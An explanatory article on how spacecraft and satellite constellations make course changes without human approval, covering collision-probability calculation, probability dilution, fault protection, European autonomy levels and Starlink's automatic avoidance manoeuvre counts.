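# Spacecraft that change course without human approval: how they decide, how they fail, and when a person should have the last word

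## What does it mean for a spacecraft to steer itself?

A spacecraft steers itself when it changes course without a person approving that change at the time. Deep-space probes, Mars landers, crewed capsules and communications satellites all do this in some phase of flight. People still write the software, set its limits and decide in advance which changes the spacecraft may make alone, so the independence is always partial. Some onboard computers only fire the engine at a moment engineers chose weeks before, while others calculate the whole burn.

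### Why a small burn goes a long way

Spacecraft spend most of their time coasting along a path set by gravity. A *manoeuvre* is a deliberate change of that path, usually made by firing thrusters. Engineers measure its size as *delta-v*, the change in velocity it produces. A larger delta-v takes more propellant, which very few spacecraft can replenish.

The amounts can be tiny. Take a satellite 500 kilometres above the Earth, moving at 7.6 kilometres per second and completing an orbit every 94 and a half minutes. Its thruster adds one centimetre per second in the direction of flight. On a road, the extra speed would put a car slightly ahead. In orbit it does the opposite: it raises the far side of the orbit by about 36 metres, the lap becomes longer, and the satellite comes round about 0.022 seconds late. In that time it would have covered 170 metres. After one lap, then, it is 170 metres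 behind the place where it would otherwise have been, after two laps 340 metres, and after a day about 2.6 kilometres. For a nearly circular orbit the displacement along the track grows roughly as

$$\Delta s \approx 3\,\Delta v\,t$$

where *t* is the time since the burn. *Improved orbit predictions using two-line elements* (2010) gives a figure of the same order, about a kilometre a day for one centimetre per second.

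The direction of the push matters as much as its size. Katz (2021), in *Dodgeball*, a physicist's study of whether satellites can evade debris, points out that a push at right angles to the plane of the orbit only makes a satellite swing back and forth across its old path, once per orbit. Applied this way, the same centimetre per second never moves the satellite more than about nine metres. After a push along the track, nothing pulls the satellite back, so its displacement keeps growing.

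A satellite's operators and everyone who flies near it therefore need an *ephemeris*, a table of its predicted positions and velocities over time, that accounts for its burns. Comparing an ephemeris with the catalogue of other tracked objects, which operators call screening, reveals *conjunctions*, or predicted close approaches between two objects in orbit. NASA's handbook on avoiding collisions (2026) recommends that operators in low orbit supply ephemerides that cover the next seven days and include every known manoeuvre. Omitting one small burn can make the predicted positions wrong by kilometres within a day or so.

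A small burn can prevent a collision only if the satellite makes it early enough. Katz calculates an extreme case, in which a satellite's own radar detects debris two kilometres away and closing at ten kilometres per second. To move aside by one metre in the remaining fifth of a second, the satellite would have to accelerate at about five times the Earth's surface gravity, which Katz thinks is likely infeasible. Acting earlier requires a much smaller burn, but waiting often shows that no burn is needed. NASA notes that the estimated risk of most conjunctions falls to a low level before the two objects meet, because further tracking makes the prediction more precise.

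### Four steps and three places to take them

A steering decision has four steps: estimate the situation, choose an action, authorise it, and carry it out. A person, software on the ground, or the spacecraft's own computer can perform each step. The thrusters are always on board, but the command to fire them can come from the ground.

Software does much of the arithmetic for NASA's uncrewed science satellites, but people choose and authorise any action to avoid a collision. A US Space Force squadron compares each satellite's predicted path with those of catalogued objects to find close approaches. Specialists at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center assess these approaches and work with the satellite's operators on a response, and the operators command any burn. NASA considers this process reliable after years of experience, but acknowledges that it does not scale easily to large constellations.

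In *ground automation*, software on Earth makes the decision and sends the command. Suppose a conjunction warning reaches a constellation's control centre at three in the morning. A program there computes a burn, checks it against the catalogue and transmits it at the next contact, and the staff find an entry in the log when they arrive. The satellite carries out the command as it would any other.

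With *onboard autonomy*, the spacecraft's computer decides whether to change course. NASA describes satellites that can use their own navigation and a programmed target to compute and execute manoeuvres without notifying ground control. SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which make thousands of avoidance manoeuvres, plan them on board, but the estimates of where debris will be come largely from tracking stations on Earth.

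Both kinds of automation make burns without a person's approval, but they fail differently. Ground software can't steer the spacecraft while the radio link is down, but it has powerful computers and direct access to other operators' plans. An onboard computer works without the link, so other operators may not know its plan. NASA therefore wants onboard systems to announce their manoeuvres before making them. The US military screens planned manoeuvres once every eight hours, and a file that just misses a run can take up to 16 hours to go through, so a spacecraft may have to wait that long to make a dodge its computer planned in seconds.

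### Why not wait for a person?

The most obvious reason for a spacecraft to steer itself is its distance from Earth. Mars is between roughly 55 and 400 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between the two planets. A controller sees a fault only after that delay, and the reply takes just as long to reach the spacecraft. The exchange therefore takes about 6 to 44 minutes, not counting the time the controller needs to decide what to do.

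Satellites near Earth have a different problem, which is that they are usually out of sight of the ground station. A satellite at 500 kilometres stays above a station's horizon for at most about twelve minutes per orbit, and because the Earth turns underneath it, many orbits miss that station altogether. More stations or relay satellites narrow the gaps, but they cost money. Designers of deep-space missions plan for much longer silences. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization's standard for operating uncrewed spacecraft (ECSS, 2025) requires them to continue normal work without ground contact for a set period. For deep-space missions this is typically ten days, plus any time during which the Sun blocks the link.

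The number of warnings is also a problem for large fleets. The uncertainty in predicting where two objects will be is much larger than the objects, so nearly all conjunctions are harmless. Katz estimates that for each one that would end in a collision, there are about (*C*/*r*)² near misses, where *C* is the uncertainty of the prediction and *r* is the radius of the satellite. His figures for low orbit, one kilometre and three metres, give about 110,000. A single satellite has too few conjunctions for this to overwhelm its operators. But if each of 5,000 satellites produced one warning a week that needed human review, the control room would face one every two minutes, day and night.

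These reasons do not all call for the same remedy. Software on the ground can handle an excess of warnings and, to some extent, the hours when staff are asleep. Signal delay and lost contact require a computer on the spacecraft. A company can choose the size of its fleet and its night shift, but it cannot shorten the time a signal takes to reach Mars.

### Consent, exception and override

A person can still have authority over a maneuver that the spacecraft calculates. Under *approval by consent*, the system acts only if a person says yes. Under *approval by exception*, it acts unless a person says no in time. An unanswered request therefore stops the burn under consent but lets it go ahead under exception. When the link is down or the controller is busy with forty other warnings, the request will probably go unanswered, and under approval by exception the burn then goes ahead without anyone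 having approved it.

NASA's advice to operators of automated constellations comes close to approval by exception. The system should report each planned manoeuvre to ground control early enough for screening, and ground control must be able to pause or abort it. Sixteen hours gives ground control enough time to use that power, but a landing on Mars would not.

An *override* occurs when one party, human or machine, cancels or replaces the other's command. A controller can cancel a burn that the computer has planned, and an onboard check can cut short a burn that a controller has ordered if a tank pressure or pointing error exceeds its limit. Once a spacecraft has begun to enter its protective mode, ECSS allows only a high-priority command sent directly to the hardware to interrupt the transition.

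People can also give a more general approval in advance. ECSS requires that ground controllers be able to switch each autonomous function on or off separately. In normal operation, a function they have switched off must stay off until they switch it on again. Controllers who switch a function on are approving a rule, and they may not see a particular manoeuvre until it is over.

### Fault protection and safe mode

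The most common onboard rules are for *fault protection*, which lets a spacecraft detect a malfunction and respond without waiting for the ground. NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous probe (NEAR), which left for the asteroid Eros in 1996, is a clear example because its rules were so simple. According to *The NEAR Command and Data Handling System* (Stott, Artis and colleagues, 1998), each rule could read up to two telemetry values, such as a voltage or a temperature, test each against a limit, and combine the two results with a logical operation. If the combined result was true, the computer executed one specific command.

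NEAR was in contact with the Earth at least several times a week. Between contacts it executed stored commands, up to 10,000 in each of two processors, while the rules ran alongside. As a lower-level safeguard, hardware timers restarted a processor if it stalled. The slowest, the "last resort timer", forced a restart if no command had arrived from the ground for 12 days, in case a fault on the spacecraft itself was preventing it from receiving them.

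NEAR was designed to enter *safe mode* when one of its rules detected a serious threat, then wait for the ground to direct a recovery. Safe mode is a minimal state in which a spacecraft secures its power and communications and does little else. Under the ECSS definition, the spacecraft can stay in safe mode unaided for much longer than the ground needs to react, and operators can reach it throughout. In survival mode, a harsher fallback, the spacecraft can still last that long unaided, but operators may not be able to reach it throughout. The standard allows a spacecraft to enter safe mode by itself, but the ground must control its recovery.

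If the limit in a rule of this kind is too tight, a noisy sensor can send a healthy spacecraft into safe mode, while a limit that is too loose can allow real damage. ECSS therefore forbids responding to a single sample of a telemetry value. It also calls for each fault to be handled at the lowest possible level of the system, so that a brief error on a data line leads to a retry rather than a shutdown.

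Stopping to wait for help works well in cruise. A probe between planets has nothing to hit, its path is predictable for weeks, and a few idle days usually mean little more than some lost science. During a landing, the same response is fatal, because a lander crosses the Martian atmosphere in about seven minutes and keeps falling while its computer restarts. A probe entering orbit arrives at several kilometres per second and must brake during one short stretch of its path. If it shuts down its engine and turns its antenna to the Earth, it will fly past the planet, even though it may still be working perfectly. Some missions have therefore disabled safe mode for the critical hours, a step that ECSS treats as a last resort. In those phases the spacecraft has to carry on with whatever still works, which requires much more of its software than stopping does.

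### How much independence: the European scale

ECSS sorts the execution of routine operations into four levels in its October 2025 edition, which replaced *Space segment operability* (2008).

| Level | Execution of the mission | Typical onboard function |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Under real-time control from the ground, with limited onboard capability for safety | Carries out stored commands for safety purposes |
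| E2 | Operations that the ground has planned and defined in advance | Stores commands in a scheduler and releases them later |
| E3 | Adaptive operations | Responds to events and runs onboard control procedures |
| E4 | Goal-oriented operations | Replans the mission to reach a goal |

The scale mostly tracks how many of the four steps of a decision happen on the spacecraft rather than on Earth. At E2, the spacecraft only carries out the decision. A probe that fires its engine at a stored time is doing what engineers chose and authorised earlier, even if nobody can reach it at that moment. At E3, the onboard computer also determines that an event has occurred and starts the response that engineers assigned to it. E4 is the first level at which the computer makes a plan that no person wrote beforehand.

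The scale doesn't cover whether a person must approve what the spacecraft does. An E4 planner could send its plan to Earth and wait for approval, while an E2 sequence can run for days with nobody watching. The standard also treats fault management separately, so a single level rarely describes a whole spacecraft. NEAR, for example, ran its science from stored sequences, which is E2, but reacted to faults by itself.

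Very little of this requires machine learning. Most flight autonomy consists of fixed rules like NEAR's and estimation algorithms, which turn imperfect measurements into a best guess of position and velocity. The usual example, the Kalman filter, predicts the next position from the laws of motion, compares the prediction with sensor measurements, and corrects it by an amount that depends on the uncertainty of each. Engineers can trace every number in such a calculation, and ECSS similarly requires that the spacecraft's final configuration after a fault response be deterministic. Press reports often call these systems "AI", though many consist only of a filter, a few thresholds and a routine that looks for the burn that uses the least fuel.

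## How does a satellite decide that it must dodge?

A satellite dodges when its *probability of collision* with another object, or Pc, exceeds a limit that people set in advance. Pc is the estimated chance that the two will touch, computed from their sizes, their predicted paths and the uncertainty of those predictions. The calculation is the same whether it is done on the ground or on board. For example, a satellite in low orbit might be due to pass about 400 metres from a piece of debris in two days.

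### From a radar track to a warning

A collision warning starts with the US military's Space Surveillance Network, whose radars and telescopes measure the positions of objects in orbit. According to Newman and Mashiku's *Conjunction Assessment* (2022), the network reliably tracks objects in low orbit down to about ten centimetres. Most of the sensors are also needed for other work, so an operator worried about one fragment can't simply order another measurement of it.

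Software fits an orbit to the measurements and projects it forward. It also produces a *covariance*, a statistical description of how uncertain the predicted position and velocity are. This uncertainty grows with time, and in low orbit much of the growth comes from air drag, which depends on the density of the upper atmosphere. That density is hard to forecast because it varies with solar activity, and some of the activity that will affect it in a few days is on a part of the Sun that has not yet turned towards the Earth.

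The military's software screens the satellite by moving an imaginary ellipsoid along its predicted path and listing every object that enters it. The ellipsoid is much larger than the region of real danger, so operators can also see what lies near the paths they might move to. For each object on the list, the software finds the *time of closest approach*, when the object and the satellite are predicted to be nearest each other. It then issues a conjunction data message, which gives both objects' positions, velocities and covariances at that time. Staff on the ground can assess the message or upload it to the satellite. Newman and Mashiku describe onboard software that calculates the risk by combining uploaded messages with the satellite's own latest position.

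Operators can tell little about the risk of a collision from a predicted miss of 400 metres alone. NASA's past conjunctions with a Pc above 1 in 10,000 had predicted misses ranging from under 100 metres to over 10 kilometres. To catch 95% of them by distance alone, operators would have to react to every predicted miss under 10 kilometres, which would also flag more than half of the harmless conjunctions. Operators also can't base a decision on the freely available catalogue of orbits, which uses a compact format called two-line elements. Its positions are typically wrong by 600 metres to 3 kilometres within the first three days, and it contains no covariances.

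### Turning a miss distance into a probability

The standard method was developed for the Space Shuttle, and Foster and Estes first described it in print in 1992. As NASA explains it, the method first subtracts one object's predicted position from the other's to get the miss distance and direction. It then adds the two covariances to get a single uncertainty, and the two radii to get a single sphere. Each radius is that of a sphere enclosing the whole object, including any solar panels, so the calculation counts some near misses as collisions. In the example, the combined radius is 10 metres, with 8.5 for the satellite and 1.5 for the debris. NASA uses 1.5 metres by default when it lacks good radar data on an object's size.

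Next, the method reduces the problem from three dimensions to two. Objects in low orbit usually pass each other at more than ten kilometres per second, so the encounter is over in milliseconds. Both paths are practically straight over that time, and the sphere sweeps out a straight tube. An error along the tube changes only when the objects pass, so the method needs to consider only errors in the plane at right angles to the relative motion. In that plane, the tube appears as a circle and the uncertainty as an ellipse. Pc is the share of the ellipse's bell-shaped probability distribution that falls inside the circle.

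If the circle is much smaller than the ellipse, the probability density hardly varies across it. Multiplying the density at the centre of the circle by the circle's area then gives a simple approximation:

$$P_c \approx \frac{R^2}{2\,\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}\,\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the combined radius of the two objects, and $x$ and $y$ are the predicted miss distances along the long and short axes of the ellipse. The standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ measure how far the true position is likely to be from the predicted one along those axes.

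Suppose the standard deviations are 200 and 100 metres and the whole 400-metre miss lies along the long axis. The first factor is 10² / (2 × 200 × 100), or 0.0025, which would be the collision probability if the prediction were a direct hit. The predicted miss is two standard deviations, so the second factor is *e*⁻², or about 0.135. Multiplying the two gives a Pc of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 3,000.

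A satellite's own computer can simplify the calculation by replacing the circle with the square that encloses it. The calculation then needs only four values of a standard function and no numerical integration, which NASA notes could matter for computations in orbit. Because the square is larger than the circle, this method slightly overstates the probability of a collision, giving about 1 in 2,300 in the example.

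The standard method is rarely wrong, but its errors can be large. NASA compared it with random simulations of 63,603 conjunctions and found a statistically significant disagreement in about 1% of them. In another case, two objects drifted past each other at about three metres per second. They stayed close for so long that their paths curved and the encounter had no single clear moment, and the standard method underestimated Pc by a factor of 330. Repeated encounters cause another kind of error. One pair of satellites had four conjunctions in about five hours. Each had a Pc below 1 in 10,000, so software that checks each conjunction separately would have taken no action, but the upper estimate of their combined risk passed that level at the third conjunction.

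### The limit and the size of the dodge

Most operators move a satellite when the chance of collision reaches 1 in 10,000, the limit NASA recommends. A more cautious mission can choose 1 in 100,000, and SpaceX's Starlink satellites act at about 3 in 10 million. None of these limits can be derived from the mathematics alone. A lower limit prevents more collisions but requires more burns, and NASA defends 1 in 10,000 as a balance that missions have been able to sustain. The chance of collision in the example is 1 in 3,000, which is high enough to require a burn under all three limits.

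Nearly all avoidance burns turn out to have been unnecessary. If every alert were exactly at the threshold, a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, a satellite would have to dodge 10,000 times, on average, to prevent one collision. NASA estimates that a catalogued object would pass within 20 metres of a satellite at an altitude of 700 kilometres about once in 160 years, yet close approaches there warrant action a few times a year.

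The limit can also depend on how much debris a collision would create. NASA accepts a limit ten times looser for low-debris conjunctions when operators face more alerts than they can handle. To identify these conjunctions, its analysts multiply half the square of the relative speed by the ratio of the lighter mass to the heavier. If the result exceeds 40,000 joules per kilogram, they expect both objects to break up completely. A 400-gram fragment striking a 500-kilogram satellite at ten kilometres per second reaches that threshold.

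Once a burn is necessary, NASA advises reducing Pc to about 1/32 of the limit or less (at least 1.5 orders of magnitude below it). With the usual limit, the target is 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 310,000. NASA's analysts found that larger reductions add less and less to a satellite's safety over its lifetime. In the example, the formula gives the target Pc at a miss distance of about 730 metres, so the satellite must move 330 metres. The first 107 metres bring Pc down to the limit. Another 223 metres are enough to divide it by 32, because the bell curve falls steeply away from its centre. Operators must then submit the new path for screening, since a burn can create new conjunctions.

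### Burn early or wait?

A small change in speed, $\Delta v$, shifts a satellite along its track by $\Delta s \approx 3\,\Delta v\,t$, where $t$ is the time between the manoeuvre and the closest approach. A shift of 330 metres requires a change of about 2.5 millimetres per second if the satellite manoeuvres twelve hours ahead, but about two centimetres per second, eight times as much, if it manoeuvres ninety minutes (roughly one orbit) ahead.

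These figures assume that the whole shift adds to the miss distance. If the two orbits cross at right angles, only about 70% of it does, so the burn must be about 1.4 times as large. In a head-on encounter almost none of it does, because the shift mainly changes where along the track the two objects pass each other, so the satellite has to change its height instead. Changing height by 330 metres takes a burn of about nine centimetres per second, and burning several days earlier does not reduce that.

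The argument for waiting is that, after most alerts, Pc falls as tracking improves. Suppose new radar measurements halve both uncertainties in the example. If the predicted miss stays at 400 metres, Pc falls to about 1 in 300,000 and the satellite can stay on course. If the new measurements put the miss at 100 metres, Pc rises to about 1 in 165. Pc would fall below 1 in 10,000 about four times in five if the original covariance was realistic.

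The two policies use roughly the same amount of propellant on average. Acting early always requires a burn of 2.5 millimetres per second, while waiting carries about one chance in five of a burn of one or two centimetres per second. The main benefit of waiting is less disruption, because four times in five the satellite avoids an interruption to its work and perhaps a second burn to restore its orbit. NASA offers no general rule for this choice and notes that staffing and the disruption from a larger burn often decide it.

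Screening a planned burn can take up to 16 hours, so operators who want to burn ninety minutes before an encounter need to submit their plan more than 17 hours before the encounter. If later measurements call for a different burn, there may be no time to screen it. A satellite without thrusters has even less freedom. It can sometimes change its path by turning to alter its air drag, but the effect takes time to build up.

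### How poor tracking can hide a collision

Better tracking usually lowers Pc, but much worse tracking lowers it too. The table keeps the predicted miss at 400 metres and changes only the uncertainties. The last column gives the Pc for the same uncertainties if the predicted miss were zero.

| Standard deviations (m) | Pc for a predicted miss of 400 m | Pc for a predicted direct hit |
|---|---|---|
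| 100 and 50 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 200 and 100 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 400 and 200 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

With uncertainties ten times those of the original example, Pc is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the usual limit for a burn. Pc is low because the possible positions are spread over such a large area that little of the probability lies inside the ten-metre circle, not because anyone has learned that the debris will miss. Specialists call this *probability dilution*. NASA compares it to guessing whether two cars in a large car park are next to each other. Someone who doesn't know where either car is will think it unlikely just because the car park is large, while someone who knows that they are on opposite sides has good evidence that they are not.

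In the last column, where the standard deviations are 1,000 and 500 metres, even a predicted direct hit only just reaches the usual limit. With larger standard deviations, no prediction can reach it, so a satellite on a collision course will receive no alarm unless the tracking improves.

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019) argue that a calculation of this kind can assign high confidence to a false statement, here that the objects will miss each other, almost regardless of the data. They call this *false confidence*. As NASA describes their position, operators should act unless they can virtually rule out a collision. One way to apply this is to keep moving the satellite until there is hardly any overlap between the regions where each object might be.

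NASA's first reply is that most missions could not do their work if they had to manoeuvre as much as this overlap rule requires. Hejduk and colleagues (2019) found that a satellite at 700 kilometres would need 6 to 10 times as many avoidance actions. The burns would also be larger. In the last row of the table, clearing the debris by three standard deviations would mean missing it by six kilometres. A burn twelve hours ahead would then have to change the satellite's speed by about four centimetres per second instead of 2.5 millimetres per second.

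The other reply is that the overlap rule is inconsistent. NASA believes that about 85% of a satellite's conjunctions are with objects too small for the catalogue, and operators can do nothing about those. Under the overlap rule, burns would get larger as knowledge of an object got worse, but there would be no burn at all for an unknown object. NASA finds it more sensible to treat a badly tracked object with a low Pc much like an untracked one and accept the risk.

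The argument about cost is strong, but the comparison with untracked objects is weaker, because operators can ask for more tracking of a catalogued object but not of one that nobody has detected. Catalogued objects are also larger, and NASA justifies avoiding them partly because hitting one could create far more debris. Neither argument shows that a low Pc means a satellite is safe, and NASA does not claim that it does. The dispute is about how much a mission should spend to guard against a danger that it cannot measure well.

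NASA allows more caution when a collision could produce a lot of debris. Analysts can then calculate the highest Pc that the predicted miss could have at any level of uncertainty. If even that maximum is below the limit, a cautious burn is hard to justify. In the example, the maximum is about 1 in 2,200, at standard deviations of roughly 280 and 140 metres. This is above the limit, so an operator with only the poor data in the last row would have good reason to request more tracking, or even to move the satellite.

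NASA also recommends a simpler safeguard, which is to act whenever the predicted miss distance is smaller than the objects' combined radius. This does little against severe dilution. With standard deviations of 2,000 and 1,000 metres, two objects on an exact collision course would be predicted to pass within ten metres of each other only about once in 40,000 times. Other researchers have proposed basing the decision on a confidence interval for the miss distance. In 2023 NASA was still evaluating that approach and expected it to produce too many false alarms.

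### When the data are too poor to act on

A high Pc does not always justify a burn either. NASA first checks whether the data are *actionable*, meaning good enough to support a decision. The stated position and uncertainty must be believable, but data with a large uncertainty can still pass. If Pc exceeds the limit despite that uncertainty, NASA treats the danger as real.

Acting on a bad estimate can cause the collision the burn was supposed to prevent. Suppose the debris appears to be 400 metres ahead of the satellite's predicted position at the closest approach, so the satellite drops back by 330 metres. If the debris is really 330 metres behind the satellite's original predicted position, the burn has moved the satellite into the debris's path. An error that large would be very rare with standard deviations of 200 and 100 metres, but quite ordinary if the true uncertainty along the track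 were ten times larger than the message stated.

Most of the checks concern the orbit that the software fitted to the tracking data. The orbit model must include the forces that matter at that altitude, such as air drag for low satellites. Analysts check whether the software discarded too many measurements as outliers, and they compare the remaining errors with the known accuracy of the sensors. Much larger errors mean that the orbit fits the measurements poorly, while smaller errors may mean that there were too few measurements to test it.

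Software that checks only the probability of collision (Pc) can classify a pass as safe when the orbit calculation has failed. When the military's software cannot compute a precise orbit, it substitutes a cruder one, with an expected error of one or two kilometres in low orbit, and inserts an enormous placeholder covariance. Any Pc computed from that covariance is practically zero.

Predictions can also extend too far beyond the measurements they are based on. If the network last tracked the debris five days ago and the closest approach is three days away, the software must project the debris's orbit over eight days. A long-standing rule of thumb is that the projection should be no longer than the period of tracking used to fit the orbit. If the fit used only six days of measurements, operators could reasonably decline to move the satellite, even at a Pc of 1 in 3,000.

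A solar storm changes the drag on both objects, but the data may still be usable. Analysts can recompute the probability of collision (Pc) with different assumed values for drag. If Pc barely changes, an error in the drag would not alter the decision. If the current estimate is already at a peak, an error would only lower Pc. If Pc could rise or fall, NASA generally uses the original estimate as the best available.

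These checks settle most cases, but NASA sends doubtful ones to experienced analysts, who examine the individual measurements and try different fits, work it describes as at least as much an art as a science. Operators outside NASA and the military do not have the same access to the measurements. They can use an orbit that passes every check, but one that fails may still be sound. An onboard computer that relies on uploaded messages has the same limitation. It can run the checks, because the message contains the necessary figures, but its designers must decide beforehand whether it should maneuver or stay on course when the data fail one.

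## How often do satellite constellations dodge without asking anyone?

SpaceX's roughly 10,000 Starlink satellites together dodge about 1,140 times a day, and no person approves the individual burns. SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres for the six months to May 2026 in a filing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses the constellation. Few other operators have to report such figures, so most of what outsiders know about automatic avoidance concerns Starlink.

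### What the satellite works out for itself

The fullest public description of how Starlink satellites dodge is *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and other engineers from NASA and SpaceX. According to the paper, a satellite normally has to stay inside a small box that moves with the rest of the constellation. About every ten minutes, its computer recalculates the satellite's position, projects its path 48 hours ahead and plans a burn if the satellite is going to leave the box. The computer then compares that path, including any burns, with the conjunction messages SpaceX has uploaded. If the risk is too high, it alters the path and checks again until it finds one that passes. It sends the new plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

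The military screens for close approaches every eight hours, which is slow for a satellite that replans every ten minutes. SpaceX therefore has a very large volume screened around each satellite, so the computer can check a new path against the close-approach messages it already has.

Routine burns are fixed 12 hours ahead, or three hours ahead for satellites climbing or descending. After that, only the avoidance software can change the plan. A satellite at its working altitude typically burns within about five hours of settling on a plan. Sometimes a burn causes a new close approach beyond the 12 hours the software checks, and SpaceX accepts that the satellite will then have to move again.

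Besides the limit of 3 in 10 million, SpaceX uses additional criteria based on miss distance, which it does not specify.

### What people still do

In 2019 people were more involved. That May, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, announced that the satellites would automatically steer around anything the US military was tracking. SatNews (2019) reported that several experts thought a single source of orbital data was not good enough to automate such decisions. A few months later, David Goldstein of SpaceX explained that the satellites used uploaded data to decide and that controllers on the ground double-checked their decisions, according to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*. The system then ran only on satellites in their operational orbits, but by 2023 it also covered those on their way up or down.

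In a later briefing to the FCC, quoted by Tesmanian, SpaceX said its satellites plan avoidance manoeuvres "without human input", with people in "an oversight role". In effect, the satellites apply a rule that SpaceX's staff have approved. Staff are also on call to answer other operators, and they monitor conjunctions with the crewed space stations. SpaceX avoids the stations separately, by designing trajectories that stay far from them.

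None of these accounts explains whether a controller can stop a burn once the satellite has planned it, or how often one has done so. SpaceX doesn't disclose what collision probability it aims for after a dodge. The FCC asks how many conjunctions the company identified and how many it acted on, but SpaceX reports only its manoeuvres and a rough count of the times it coordinated with other operators. *A Networking Perspective on Starlink's Self-Driving LEO Mega-Constellation* describes the onboard system as proprietary. The US government's Office of Space Commerce has an agreement with SpaceX to evaluate its avoidance software, so some outside scrutiny is possible.

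The tracking data have changed a great deal since 2023. Starlink satellites carry star trackers, cameras that use the stars to work out which way a satellite is pointing, and SpaceX now uses nearly 30,000 of them to detect passing objects. In *Stargaze*, an announcement from early 2026, SpaceX claims that this system delivers screening results within minutes. The company opened it to outside operators in August (SmallSat News, 2026).

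SpaceX's main example is an encounter in late 2025. Another company's satellite, whose operator did not share its plans, was due to pass about nine kilometres from a Starlink satellite. Five hours before the closest approach, the other satellite made a burn that cut the predicted distance to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned a dodge within an hour. SpaceX argues that the dodge might have failed if it had needed human approval.

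That example is better evidence for fast tracking than for leaving people out. With screening every eight hours, the warning might not have arrived in time. But once the satellite had its plan, about four hours remained, enough time for a controller to approve it. A control room could not, however, give the same attention to a new burn every 76 seconds.

### Why the numbers rose fourfold

SpaceX has reported its manoeuvres every six months for several years. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (Turyshev, 2026) gives a total of 6,873 for the half-year to May 2022. The table shows the four most recent periods. The rate for 2024 assumes a fleet of 6,000 satellites.

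| Half-year to | Avoidance manoeuvres | Average per day | Per satellite per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 | 277 | about 17 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 | 793 | 37 to 44, depending on generation |
| November 2025 | 148,696 | 813 | about 36 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 | 1,138 | 36 (Gen 1) and 46 (Gen 2) |

Part of the rise is simply growth. The fleet went from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 in June 2026, according to Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The rest comes from more burns per satellite, and nearly all of that increase came in one step, in the half-year to May 2025. De Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, points out that SpaceX lowered its threshold in that period, so the jump reveals little about how crowded the orbits had become. (Turyshev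 gives a rate of about 35 for the half-year before, but 50,666 manoeuvres by some 6,000 satellites cannot produce it.)

In 2022, Starlink satellites dodged when the chance of collision reached 1 in 100,000, according to a SpaceX reply to NASA quoted in Wccftech's *Starlink Responds To NASA Concerns & Shares Key Safety Features*. Turyshev finds signs of a later limit near 5 in a million and puts the early 2026 limit at about 1 in a million, while SpaceX gives a limit of 3 in 10 million in its July 2026 filing. Public records don't show exactly when these limits changed.

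Most of the past year's increase in manoeuvres came from Gen 2, the generation of Starlink satellites that SpaceX is still expanding. In the half-year to May 2025, Gen 1 made 59,414 manoeuvres and Gen 2 made 84,990, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). Over the same period a year later, Gen 1, which SpaceX is retiring, made 65,137, a rise of 10%. Gen 2 made 142,015, a rise of 67%.

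The count also includes repeated manoeuvres to avoid the same objects. The ten objects that Starlink dodged most often are all other operators' satellites, and together they account for 13,541 manoeuvres, or 6.5% of the total. One Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, caused 1,809, about ten a day.

All of these figures come from SpaceX and are hard to check independently. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Starlink Constellation*, looked for unusual movements in public orbit data from August 2025 to January 2026. In five groups of satellites, containing about two-thirds of the fleet, they found about 197 apparent avoidance movements a day. They consider this consistent with a SpaceX figure of about 275 a day, but that was the rate in 2024, and by late 2025 SpaceX was reporting about 810.

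The gap does not show that SpaceX exaggerates, because Ali and colleagues counted only movements that stood out strongly from those of neighbouring satellites. A burn of a few millimetres per second could easily disappear in the errors of the public data. They also classed a movement as avoidance if it came within a day of a reported conjunction above the threshold, and satellites have so many conjunctions that some of these matches could be coincidence. Their work confirms that the satellites move often but cannot verify the total.

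### How many collisions did the dodges prevent?

Even an accurate count of manoeuvres would not show how many collisions they prevented, because that also depends on how likely each collision was. If the collision probability before each of the 207,152 manoeuvres in the half-year to May 2026 had been exactly 3 in 10 million, they would have prevented 0.06 collisions on average. If it had been 5 in a million before each of the 50,666 manoeuvres in the half-year to November 2024, they would have prevented 0.25, about four times as many with a quarter of the manoeuvres.

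Both results are minimums, because some burns start when the risk is much higher. At the other extreme, *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) estimates that if every satellite stopped manoeuvring and lost control of its orientation, an approach that could lead to a collision involving a Starlink satellite would occur about every six days, or some 30 times in half a year. But that scenario also removes the routine burns that keep Starlink satellites out of each other's way, so avoidance doesn't explain all of the difference. SpaceX could narrow this range by publishing the collision probability before and after each dodge.

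Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, expects a collision despite the manoeuvres. He told Pultarova that each dodge leaves a risk of about one in a million, and that Starlink could make its millionth manoeuvre as early as June 2027. At that risk, a million manoeuvres would lead to one collision on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. Lewis's one-in-a-million estimate looks too high for Starlink's current practice, because its satellites move when the risk reaches 3 in 10 million, and a dodge should not leave them at greater risk than before. If each burn reduced the risk to 1/32 of that threshold, as NASA advises, a million burns would leave a total risk of about 1%.

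Lewis has a stronger argument based on the conjunctions that satellites do not dodge. In *Safety Considerations for Large Constellations of Satellites*, Lewis and Skelton multiply the number of conjunctions in a year by their average collision probability to get the expected number of collisions, λ. The chance of at least one collision is then 1 − *e*^−λ. They conclude that some constellations face more than a 10% chance of a collision each year, even after allowing for avoidance. Their inputs for Starlink in 2022 come to about 530,000 conjunctions with an average collision probability of one in a million, which gives a roughly 40% chance of at least one collision that year.

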